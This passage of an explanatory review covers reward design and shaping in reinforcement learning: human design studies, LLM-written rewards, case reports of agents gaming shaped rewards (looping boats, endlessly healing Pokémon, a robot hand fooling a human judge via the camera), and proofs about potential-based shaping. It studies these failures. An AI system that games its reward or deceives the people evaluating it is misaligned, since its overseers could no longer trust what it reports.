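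Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make the designer's job easier. Reward weights that work in every environment are often hard to find, because a change that improves behavior in one environment can worsen it in another. Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combined the rewards by multiplying the probabilities above.

They tested this with online workers, who adjusted sliders until a simulated agent followed a path shown on the screen. In one study, 30 people set weights for a grid with different kinds of terrain. In the other, 60 people set four weights that determined how far a robot arm stayed from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than designing one reward for all of them. In new environments, separate design also made the gap between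 the agent's return and the best possible return 70% smaller.

In further grid experiments, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. It largely disappeared when each contained only two, because there was little to balance, or all five, because the designer then had to balance every type in every environment.

The studies left out two difficult parts of real reward design. Participants could see the correct behaviour and only had to reproduce it. A planner also computed the result of each change, so they didn't have to wait for an agent to learn.

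### Scoring a reward before training

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient lets a designer check a reward without training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it by comparing two rankings of the same set of outcomes, one by a person and one by the returns that the reward gives them. If neither ranking has ties, the coefficient is

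(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Their illustration uses the driving returns from the earlier example: 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs that these four outcomes form, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

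Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Without it, 55% of them did no better than guessing. In both cases they could see the correct ranking of 12 example runs, so they could have calculated the coefficient themselves.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of a reward's eight terms instead of choosing between finished rewards. The reward was for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change to the weights, and five didn't. Agents trained with the final rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time,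 compared with 20% for the other group.

The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The group without the coefficient had an average success rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. With five people in the group, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have doubled.

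### What small groups and reported effort can't settle

The same caution applies to the other percentages. If Booth and colleagues' 30 participants were a random sample, the true share of people who write invalid rewards for this task could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. But they weren't, and an experienced engineer with a month to spend might do much better than a student with an hour. On the other hand, mistakes might be more common with other rewards, because a reward with four numbers is far simpler than most and the participants knew exactly what they were trying to achieve.

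The finding that nearly everyone uses trial and error rests on designers' own accounts of their past work. It is believable, and 28 of Booth and colleagues' 30 participants tried more than one reward while the researchers watched. But "trial and error" could mean two attempts or two hundred, so these accounts don't measure how much work it takes to design a reward.

People's reported effort can also change more than the amount of work they do. In the Lunar Lander study, people who saw the coefficient rated their workload about 30% lower than the other group did, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50. The coefficient may have made each change less frustrating, or people may have felt better because they had a number to improve. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was still laborious, and then trained reward models directly on an expert's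 preferences.

### Handing the work to a language model

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model does the designer's writing and revising. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each reward.
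3. The system scores every policy on the task itself and keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward, its score and a summary of how each term changed during training. It then writes a new batch.

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared Eureka with five later systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). In one round on a button-pressing task, the robot's success rate ranged from 0% with Eureka's worst reward to 89% with its best. The language model's first attempts can therefore be as unreliable as a person's, but the system can try many rewards and discard most of them. A typical search in the comparison trained 40 policies.

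According to the paper, rewards from such systems typically far surpass human-written ones. It suggests that much of the benefit comes from trying many rewards and keeping the best. With a fixed total of 16 rewards, Eureka did about as well with one large batch as with several rounds of revision on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. Revision helped on the other three, which were not among the easy tasks. The researchers also tested 30 refinements to the loop, such as giving the model tips on reward design, and only four clearly helped.

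### Where generated rewards go wrong

Most of that evidence comes from robot control. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied sparse-reward tasks in which an agent usually has to complete several steps in order. They used mainly MiniGrid worlds and trained every agent with PPO. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives average success rates over ten runs:

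| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On DoorKey and KeyCorridor, the generated rewards took agents from almost always failing to often succeeding. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent only has to navigate to a goal, every added reward lowered the average, including the ones people wrote. The KeyCorridor result is unstable, since a repeat with five runs reached only 55%.

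When first attempts failed, it was usually because the model's reward function either got the environment wrong, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions, or rewarded something the agent could do over and over, such as stepping forward. Random variation in training mattered much less. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on DoorKey with the same generated reward, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points when they used different generated rewards.

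The revised rewards in the table also benefited from warnings about common mistakes, which the model received only when it was revising. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, giving the model the same warnings and a full description of the environment before its first attempt. Claude Opus 5 then reached 91% on DoorKey and 84% on KeyCorridor at the first attempt, and just under 100% on both after revision. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six gains from revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Clear instructions, which a person had to write, seem to account for much of the improvement.

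Automatic feedback can also mislead the language model. Wang and colleagues' system warned of reward hacking whenever an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. Two running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning every time. The model responded by removing reward terms that had been helping.

### The score still has to come from somewhere

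Eureka's third step needs a way to score each policy. A test of whether a button was pressed is easy to write, and a designer who can write such a test no longer has to invent the intermediate rewards. Writing a score for a task like driving raises most of the problems that Knox and colleagues describe.

The Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers found the same difficulty in their benchmarks. Two of them watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had done so naturally. In two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed hard enough to cause severe pain.

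This was a small check with only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper. They agreed closely about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less about whether its behaviour was natural (0.54), so naturalness would be hard to turn into a score.

Some systems avoid a written score by having a vision model judge the videos. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes one such system, which ranked above all but one of the published methods that used the benchmark's score. But the model can judge only what the video shows, and some things, such as contact force, are hard to see. In some clips, the camera angle hid whether the robot had done the task. The model scored them anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when they watched the clips themselves.

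## Case reports of agents exploiting shaped rewards

Although most failed reward functions never appear in a paper, a few researchers have described theirs in enough detail to show what the agent did and why it paid. Their reports point to four kinds of fault in added rewards:

- a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly by going round in a loop
- a measurement that some other act also satisfies
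- a subgoal worth more than the goal
- a bonus on every step, which makes finishing the task costly.

Some cases have more than one of these faults.

### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

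Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal is outside that circle, each lap brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres farther away. The agent can be rewarded for the same 40 metres on every lap, whereas riding straight to the goal earns the reward for each metre only once.

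Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the problem in a short row of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1 in total. Without discounting, the agent always gains by making one more loop before it finishes. The designer can prevent this by also subtracting 3 for a step back, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping. The loop then gives −2, as it did without the added rewards.

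Designers still use one-sided progress rewards. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one for a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting pillars:

λ max(0, d_before − d_after),

where d is the distance from the hand to the target. It doesn't penalise the arm for moving away, because the arm may need to go around a pillar. But another part of the reward subtracts d on every step. Moving back and forth over a distance x earns λx every two steps and costs about 2d, so looping pays only if λ is large or the hand is already close to the target. The bicycle's reward might have worked with a similar cost.

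In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell reported a similar failure with a soccer-playing robot. The designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. Parr (2024) writes in *Shaping* that the robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it again and again without trying to score. A robot beside the ball can touch it far more often than it can score, so small rewards for each touch soon add up to more than the reward for a goal.

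A loop can also depend on what the opponent does. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles in which each unit in one army is a separate agent. Its designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, and rewarded them for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy units can regrow their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to regrow and damage them again.

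### The boat that never finished its race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent on the game's score. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after the boat knocked them over. It circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally, so better training on the same reward would not have fixed the problem.

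The targets in CoastRunners were part of the game's own scoring system. OpenAI did not add them, although researchers often cite the game as an example of bad reward shaping. The score works as a partial reward for human players, who already know they are supposed to win the race. OpenAI's mistake was to use the score as the whole reward for an agent that had no other information about that goal.

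To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents win too rarely for winning to be the only reward, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

### Endless battles in Pokémon Red

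*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) trained agents from scratch to play roughly the first fifth of a game in which the player explores a world and battles with a team of creatures. The study also removed individual rewards to see what changed, which makes its evidence stronger than a report of one odd result.

The agents earned 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle, and 0.005 for each new square they visited. They also earned rewards for gaining levels and for regaining health, including 2.5 for restoring a creature from no health to full health. Healing helps the agents progress because a creature with no health can't fight. But the agents lost no reward when their creatures got hurt. OpenAI Five's reward avoided this problem by counting both gains and losses of health.

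The agent's first Pokémon was Squirtle, Charmander or Bulbasaur, depending on the experiment. Bulbasaur can drain health from an opponent, and the agents that started with it learned to fight wild Zubats, which can drain the health back. These battles were nearly endless, and the agent earned a reward whenever Bulbasaur regained health. Before Bulbasaur ran out of health, the agent took it to a healing centre and collected another reward.

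The table gives averages over five training runs. Mt. Moon is the cave where the agents fought the Zubats, and Cerulean City is on the other side.

| First creature | Healing reward | Heals per episode | Reached Mt. Moon | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399 | 94% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 9 | 95% | 26% |
| Charmander | Yes | 26 | 67% | 53% |
| Charmander | No | 3 | 92% | 88% |
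| Squirtle | Yes | 13 | 97% | 85% |
| Squirtle | No | 1 | 97% | 91% |

Skilled human players healed about 23 times and always reached the city. With Bulbasaur, the healing reward clearly caused the failure, since removing it ended the constant healing and let some agents get through the cave.

Squirtle agents that received the healing reward, however, beat the game's second major opponent in 27% of episodes, compared with 7% for those that didn't. Results varied a lot between runs, so this difference is uncertain, but the same reward may have helped with one creature while ruining training with another. A designer who tested only Squirtle could easily have missed the problem.

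### A loop that was not the best policy

The bicycle in Klassen's example keeps looping because that earns more reward than anything else it could do. Agents can also get stuck in a loop even when another policy would earn more.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents exploiting a shaped reward in DoorKey, the key-and-door task that Wang and colleagues also used. The reward depended on keeping several "needs" low, including needs to explore, grasp objects and open things. These needs grew back over time. Some agents learned to pick up and drop objects repeatedly, which kept the need to grasp low while the needs to explore and open stayed near their maximum. Picking up and dropping made up about half or more of these agents' actions in recorded episodes.

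The number of agents that did this rose with the growth rate of the needs, from none of 20 at 1/160 to 4 of 20 at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The paper describes the loop as a result of how the agents learned, not as the best policy for the reward. Similarly, Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents returned to old squares even though crossing the grid would have earned more. Designers therefore can't ensure that an agent finishes a task just by checking that finishing it earns the most.

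### Measurements that another act also satisfies

Popov and colleagues explain that their robot arm flipped a Lego brick because one version of the grasping reward measured the brick's position from the wrong point, but they don't say which point.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a fuller account in *Specification gaming*. They say the reward measured the height of the brick's underside when the arm was not touching it. Flipping the brick upside down puts its underside a full brick's height above the table, and is much easier than lifting the brick and lining it up with another one. Both teams worked at DeepMind, so Krakovna and colleagues may have known details that the original paper leaves out.

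In the published experiments, the arm gets the grasping reward only for holding the brick off the table, so flipping the brick would not earn it. In another failed version, the arm did grasp the brick, but the rewards for reaching and grasping taught it to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. Those rewards did not measure whether the arm was ready for the next stage.

In a more recent example, a humanoid robot had to move its hand to a series of targets. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that rewarding the robot for being close to a target, while automatically generating new targets, could let it accumulate reaches that weren't genuine. The researchers then set a minimum distance for new targets. They also counted a reach only if the hand had moved far enough from its starting point and arrived within a time limit.

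Multiplying reward terms can create the same kind of fault. Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot simulator, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by its alignment with the command, which is 1 when it faces the right way and −1 when it faces the opposite way. When a robot faces away from the commanded direction and reverses, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive, and the robots learned to drive backwards.

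The tutorial points out that reversing might be acceptable, since the robot still goes in the commanded direction. It is a fault only if the designer wants the robot to face forwards. Replacing the alignment *a* with e^*a*, which is always positive, made the robots turn round. At a speed of *v*, reversing in the commanded direction then earns about −0.37*v*, while driving forwards earns about 2.72*v*.

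### Subgoals worth more than the goal

An agent can neglect the task without getting stuck in a loop if enough partial reward is available elsewhere. When Pleines and colleagues multiplied the reward for visiting new squares in Pokémon Red by ten, 40 new squares became worth as much as an important battle, down from 400. The agents explored almost constantly and avoided battles and menus to save time. They beat the first major opponent in 4% of episodes, compared with 99% under the original reward.

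These agents visited about 3,280 squares per episode, which gave them a reward of about 164, while events gave them at most 33. Under the original reward, agents visited more squares, about 4,280, because winning battles gave them more time and opened up more of the map. They received only about 21 for exploring and up to 104 for events.

Without the exploration reward, agents visited 35 squares on average and never reached a milestone. The reward was necessary for learning with this algorithm but harmful at ten times the size, which helps explain why designers spend so much time adjusting weights.

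Discounting can also make a subgoal worth more than the goal. In one experiment, agents that chose their own first creature consistently chose Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first major opponent. Choosing any creature earned an immediate reward of 2, and Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle. With a discount factor of 0.997, delaying that reward by one step reduced its value by 0.006. Beating the opponent also earned 2, but took over 3,000 steps, so at the time of the choice that reward was worth less than 0.00025. The agents therefore gained more by saving one step than they could from winning the battle.

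### Bonuses that make finishing costly

If an agent earns a bonus of *b* on every step until it finishes, never finishing is worth

b / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 per step adds up to 25 if the agent collects it indefinitely, so a single reward of 10 for finishing would not be enough to make the agent stop. The designer might have added the bonus to keep the agent near the goal, but it also gives the agent a reason not to reach it.

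In one failed attempt by Popov and colleagues to train an agent to stack bricks, the agent held the brick but wouldn't stack it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it started to receive the stacking reward. They don't give the reward amounts for that attempt. In the rewards they published, a stacked brick earns more per step than a held one, so stacking is better in the long run. But an agent that has never stacked a brick has only experienced losing the grasping reward.

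*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent had to climb a ladder to get the key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The reward function rewarded it for being close to success, and completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. This reward function was learned rather than written by hand, but it acted like a shaped reward because it rewarded a position that usually comes before success.

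### What these cases say about frequency

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Their collection covers much more than shaped rewards. In one example, a simulated walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. In another, a robot hand hovered between a camera and an object so that a human judge thought it was holding the object.

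Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved. They were looking for surprising behaviour, including impressive successes such as AlphaGo's unexpected moves in Go, so researchers whose shaped rewards worked as planned would have had no reason to contribute. Neither collection records how many rewards people tried without problems, so a failure rate can't be calculated from either.

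The collections show that agents exploit added rewards without being told to look for loopholes, and how they do it. One well-described case is enough to establish this. The collections are less reliable about details, because stories change as people retell them. Parr's lecture notes attribute the bicycle's circling to a bonus for balancing, which would be a different kind of fault from the one Randløv and Alstrøm reported. Krakovna and colleagues call the CoastRunners targets a shaping reward, and Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game. These errors matter when a designer uses a case to decide what to fix.

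In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a loophole into the reward for a simulated cleaning robot, which depended on how many squares a cheap sensor registered as clean. The agent learned to cover dirt with rugs and never took any to the bin. Osei could measure the gap between the reward and the real objective exactly. But the loophole was in the main reward, and the shaping was potential-based, so the result isn't evidence against shaping. It also can't show how often designers create loopholes by accident.

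The Pokémon study comes closer to measuring how often agents exploit shaped rewards because it reports repeated runs. Besides the Bulbasaur agents, agents in three other setups exploited healing in at least one of the five runs for each setup, by fighting near the player's home and returning to the player's mother to heal. With so few runs, the true rates could be very different. The DoorKey results went from none of 20 agents to 18 of 20 when one setting changed, which suggests that there may be no single rate.

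A reward can be flawed even if the agent in a given run doesn't exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so a reward that has worked for years can fail when someone trains a better agent on it.

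## Proofs about which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Many of the rewards in the previous section failed because circling, waiting or repeating a subgoal earned the agent more reward than finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping cannot cause this problem in any task. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score, its *potential* Φ(s), and adds a reward based on how that score changes.

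### Why a lap earns nothing

In the previous section's row of states, which comes from Klassen's talk on Ng, Harada and Russell's paper, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step and a bonus of 3 for each step forward. If it moves from A to B to C and then back through B to A, its total reward is 6 − 4 = 2.

Now suppose A has a potential of 0, B has 3 and C has 6, and the agent receives the difference in potential whenever it moves. The forward steps still earn 3 each, but the backward steps now lose 3 each. The bonuses cancel, so the agent loses 4 per lap, just as it did before the designer added anything. They cancel on any route back. If a side road ran straight from C to A, the agent would lose 6 in potential by taking it, which is everything it gained on the way out.

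When the agent discounts later rewards, the added reward has to include the discount factor:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 0.99, the lap works out like this:

| Step | Added reward F | Value at the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 | 2.970 |
| B to C | 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94 | 2.911 |
| C to B | 0.99 × 3 − 6 = −3.03 | −2.970 |
| B to A | 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3.00 | −2.911 |

The last column adds up to 0. The same cancellation happens on any path, because the potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is the potential it loses on leaving. Over an episode of T steps, only the two ends remain:

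γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, every episode from the same starting state receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

### Why the ranking of actions stays the same

The proof starts from the equation that the best policy's Q-function satisfies, where E means the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again inside the maximum, which changes nothing overall:

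Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂ for Q − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ].

This is the same equation for the task with the shaping reward included. With discounting, it has only one solution, so the shaped Q-function must be the original Q-function minus Φ(s).

Φ(s) depends on the state but not on the action, so it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. At the start of the grid in the first section, moving right was worth 0.689 and moving up 0.683. If the starting square has a potential of 0.5, these values become 0.189 and 0.183, and moving right is still better.

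Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best without shaping is also 0.1 below the best with shaping, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

### What goes wrong with other bonuses

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Suppose a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state, but no choice of Φ can produce it. Then, for some choice of transition probabilities and reward, adding the bonus makes a worse policy look best.

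The theorem shows that, once the designer has picked the bonus, there is some task in which it misleads, but this need not be the designer's own task. On the grid, for example, the bonus for moving right or down does no harm if the goal reward is large enough. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested an unprotected bonus on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it did much less damage than on the grid. The aim there was to keep the episode going, so an agent that collected the bonus forever was also doing roughly what the designer wanted.

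Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged when the task is known. The designer can multiply the whole reward by a positive number. The designer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to two states equally often, the designer can add 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 1 from the reward for reaching the other.

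Their widest class allows any reward R′ for which some function Ψ satisfies

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions and only for those. For example, a reward of 0 for a best action and −1 for any other action meets this condition, with Ψ equal to 0 everywhere. It would also make learning very easy. But to write it, the designer has to know the best action in every state already. Potential-based shaping is special because it is safe even when the designer knows nothing about how the task works.

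### The best hint is the solution

The theorem allows any potential, even a random one, so a potential that leaves the best behaviour unchanged may not help the agent learn. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V\*(s), which is the best return available from each state. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped Q-value of 0, and any other action has a negative Q-value equal in size to the return the agent would lose by taking it. The agent no longer has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions, because the immediate reward already reflects them.

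However, V\* is what the agent was supposed to learn, so in practice the designer has to guess it. A designer who already knew V\* could get the best policy from it without training.

Ng, Harada and Russell used a reasonable guess in their experiments. In one grid, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so at a distance of 20 squares it needs about 25 steps. They set the potential to minus this estimated number of steps. They also tried half that potential to see how shaping worked with a poorer guess.

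In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. If the agent has completed n of these five stages, and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

Each flag raises the potential by t/5, which gives the agent a partial reward that it cannot exploit by repeating a stage.

### Shaping as a head start

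*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial value estimates.

Suppose two Q-learning agents have the same experiences. The first starts with estimates of 0 and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping reward, but its estimates for each state start at Φ(s). The first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

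r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ].

These are the same terms in a different order. Both agents make the same correction, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). An agent that picks the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves, therefore behaves the same way in both cases.

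This explains why the agent can't keep benefiting from the added reward instead of doing the task. A starting estimate influences early choices, but experience gradually overwrites it. The method is also close to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge of the task into the initial value estimates rather than the reward. Wiewiora recommends doing that for small tasks because it is simpler. With a neural network, the starting estimates are harder to set, and the proof does not automatically apply.

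The equivalence also shows that even a constant potential can change how an agent explores. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every state except the goal has a potential of 1. With γ = 0.99, the reward for an ordinary step is now 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the reward for the step into the goal is 1 − 1 = 0. This potential penalises every step that doesn't reach the goal, without indicating where the goal is. Adding it is equivalent to starting every estimate at 1. Koenig and Simmons proved that starting this way can replace an exponentially long random search with a polynomial one.

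A constant potential of −1 has the opposite effect. Each ordinary step earns 0.01, so the first action the agent tries in a state immediately looks better than the others, and a greedy agent keeps repeating it. The best policy doesn't change, but the agent may take far longer to find it. This can easily happen by accident, because a natural choice of potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, which is below zero everywhere except at the goal.

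Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore suggest adding a constant to the potential. This keeps the designer's ranking of states but changes which steps earn a positive reward. They found it helped in grids and in two standard control tasks.

### Where episodes end

The cancellation leaves one term, γᵀΦ(s_T), that depends on where the episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how it can change the best policy. From some state with a potential of 0, an agent can end the episode in one of two ways:

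| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109.9 |

The agent should choose the second, but the shaped reward favours the first. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 restores the original rewards of 0 and 100. When the episode ends, the agent then loses any potential it has gained, just as it would by returning to the start.

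Giving no shaping reward on the last step, as an earlier suggestion proposed, doesn't work. The designer could give the same misleading potentials to the states just before the end, and the agent would keep the shaping reward it got for reaching them.

Grześ's rule also applies when an episode ends because time runs out. The agent could be in any state at that point, so the same state may need a potential of 0 in one episode and its usual potential in another.

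### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case with a shaping reward of

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where the subscript is the time at which the agent is in that state.

When an agent leaves a state, the formula must subtract the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Ignoring discounting, suppose an agent gains 3 by moving from A, with a potential of 0, to B, with a potential of 3. While it is there, the designer lowers B's potential to 1. When the agent returns to A, the formula subtracts 3, which cancels the gain. Subtracting the new value instead would leave the agent with 2 in extra reward from the round trip.

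Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this mistake can occur in algorithms that store past steps and train on them again later. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the ordinary formula for that moment, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

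Several recent methods use potentials that change during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. *APF+* (2025) learns a potential from information collected during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text and improves the potential throughout training.

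The last of these relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to rule out any bias towards worse policies. Bahrpeyma argues more cautiously that if the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or policy, the theorem applies only to a larger decision problem in which those are part of the state, so it does not guarantee that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

### A conversion that did not work

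Some hints are hard to write as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If the expert gives both a potential of 1, the added reward for moving from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action is not encouraged.

Their solution lets the designer write any bonus, which the algorithm then turns into a potential. The agent trains a second value function on the bonus with its sign reversed, and uses the changing estimates as potentials. They proved that once these estimates settle, the resulting shaping reward equals the designer's bonus on average. The grid agent in the first section used this method to learn quickly from the hint to move right or down.

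The conversion does not protect the best policy, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed. Anna Harutyunyan, the first author of the original paper, was also an author of the correction. The potential in this method depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaped Q-function is

Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

The amount subtracted can now differ between actions and change their ranking. After the first step of training, the potential's current values matter, so the original paper was wrong to argue that only the initial values mattered and that starting them all at 0 would make the method safe.

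Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a four-square grid with deliberately bad advice that gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the best route, but an agent using the conversion did not, even with more exploration.

Adding the current potential back before choosing an action fixed the problem. But the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent given no advice, even when the advice was good. A bonus for good moves makes their potentials more and more negative, so the correction takes away more than the agent has gained from the earlier potentials, which were closer to zero.

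Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it only to influence its choices, with an influence that falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes. This sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task, and the agent recovered from bad advice on the small grid. However, the researchers tuned how long the advice lasted. The best settings on the small grid were 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good, so a designer who is unsure whether the advice is good will not know which to choose.

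Novelty bonuses can also change which behaviour is best, since they are rarely potential-based. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted them to a potential-based form in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, using the bonuses the agent expects to collect later as the basis for the potential. In DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. The conversion is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if no bonus depends on later actions.

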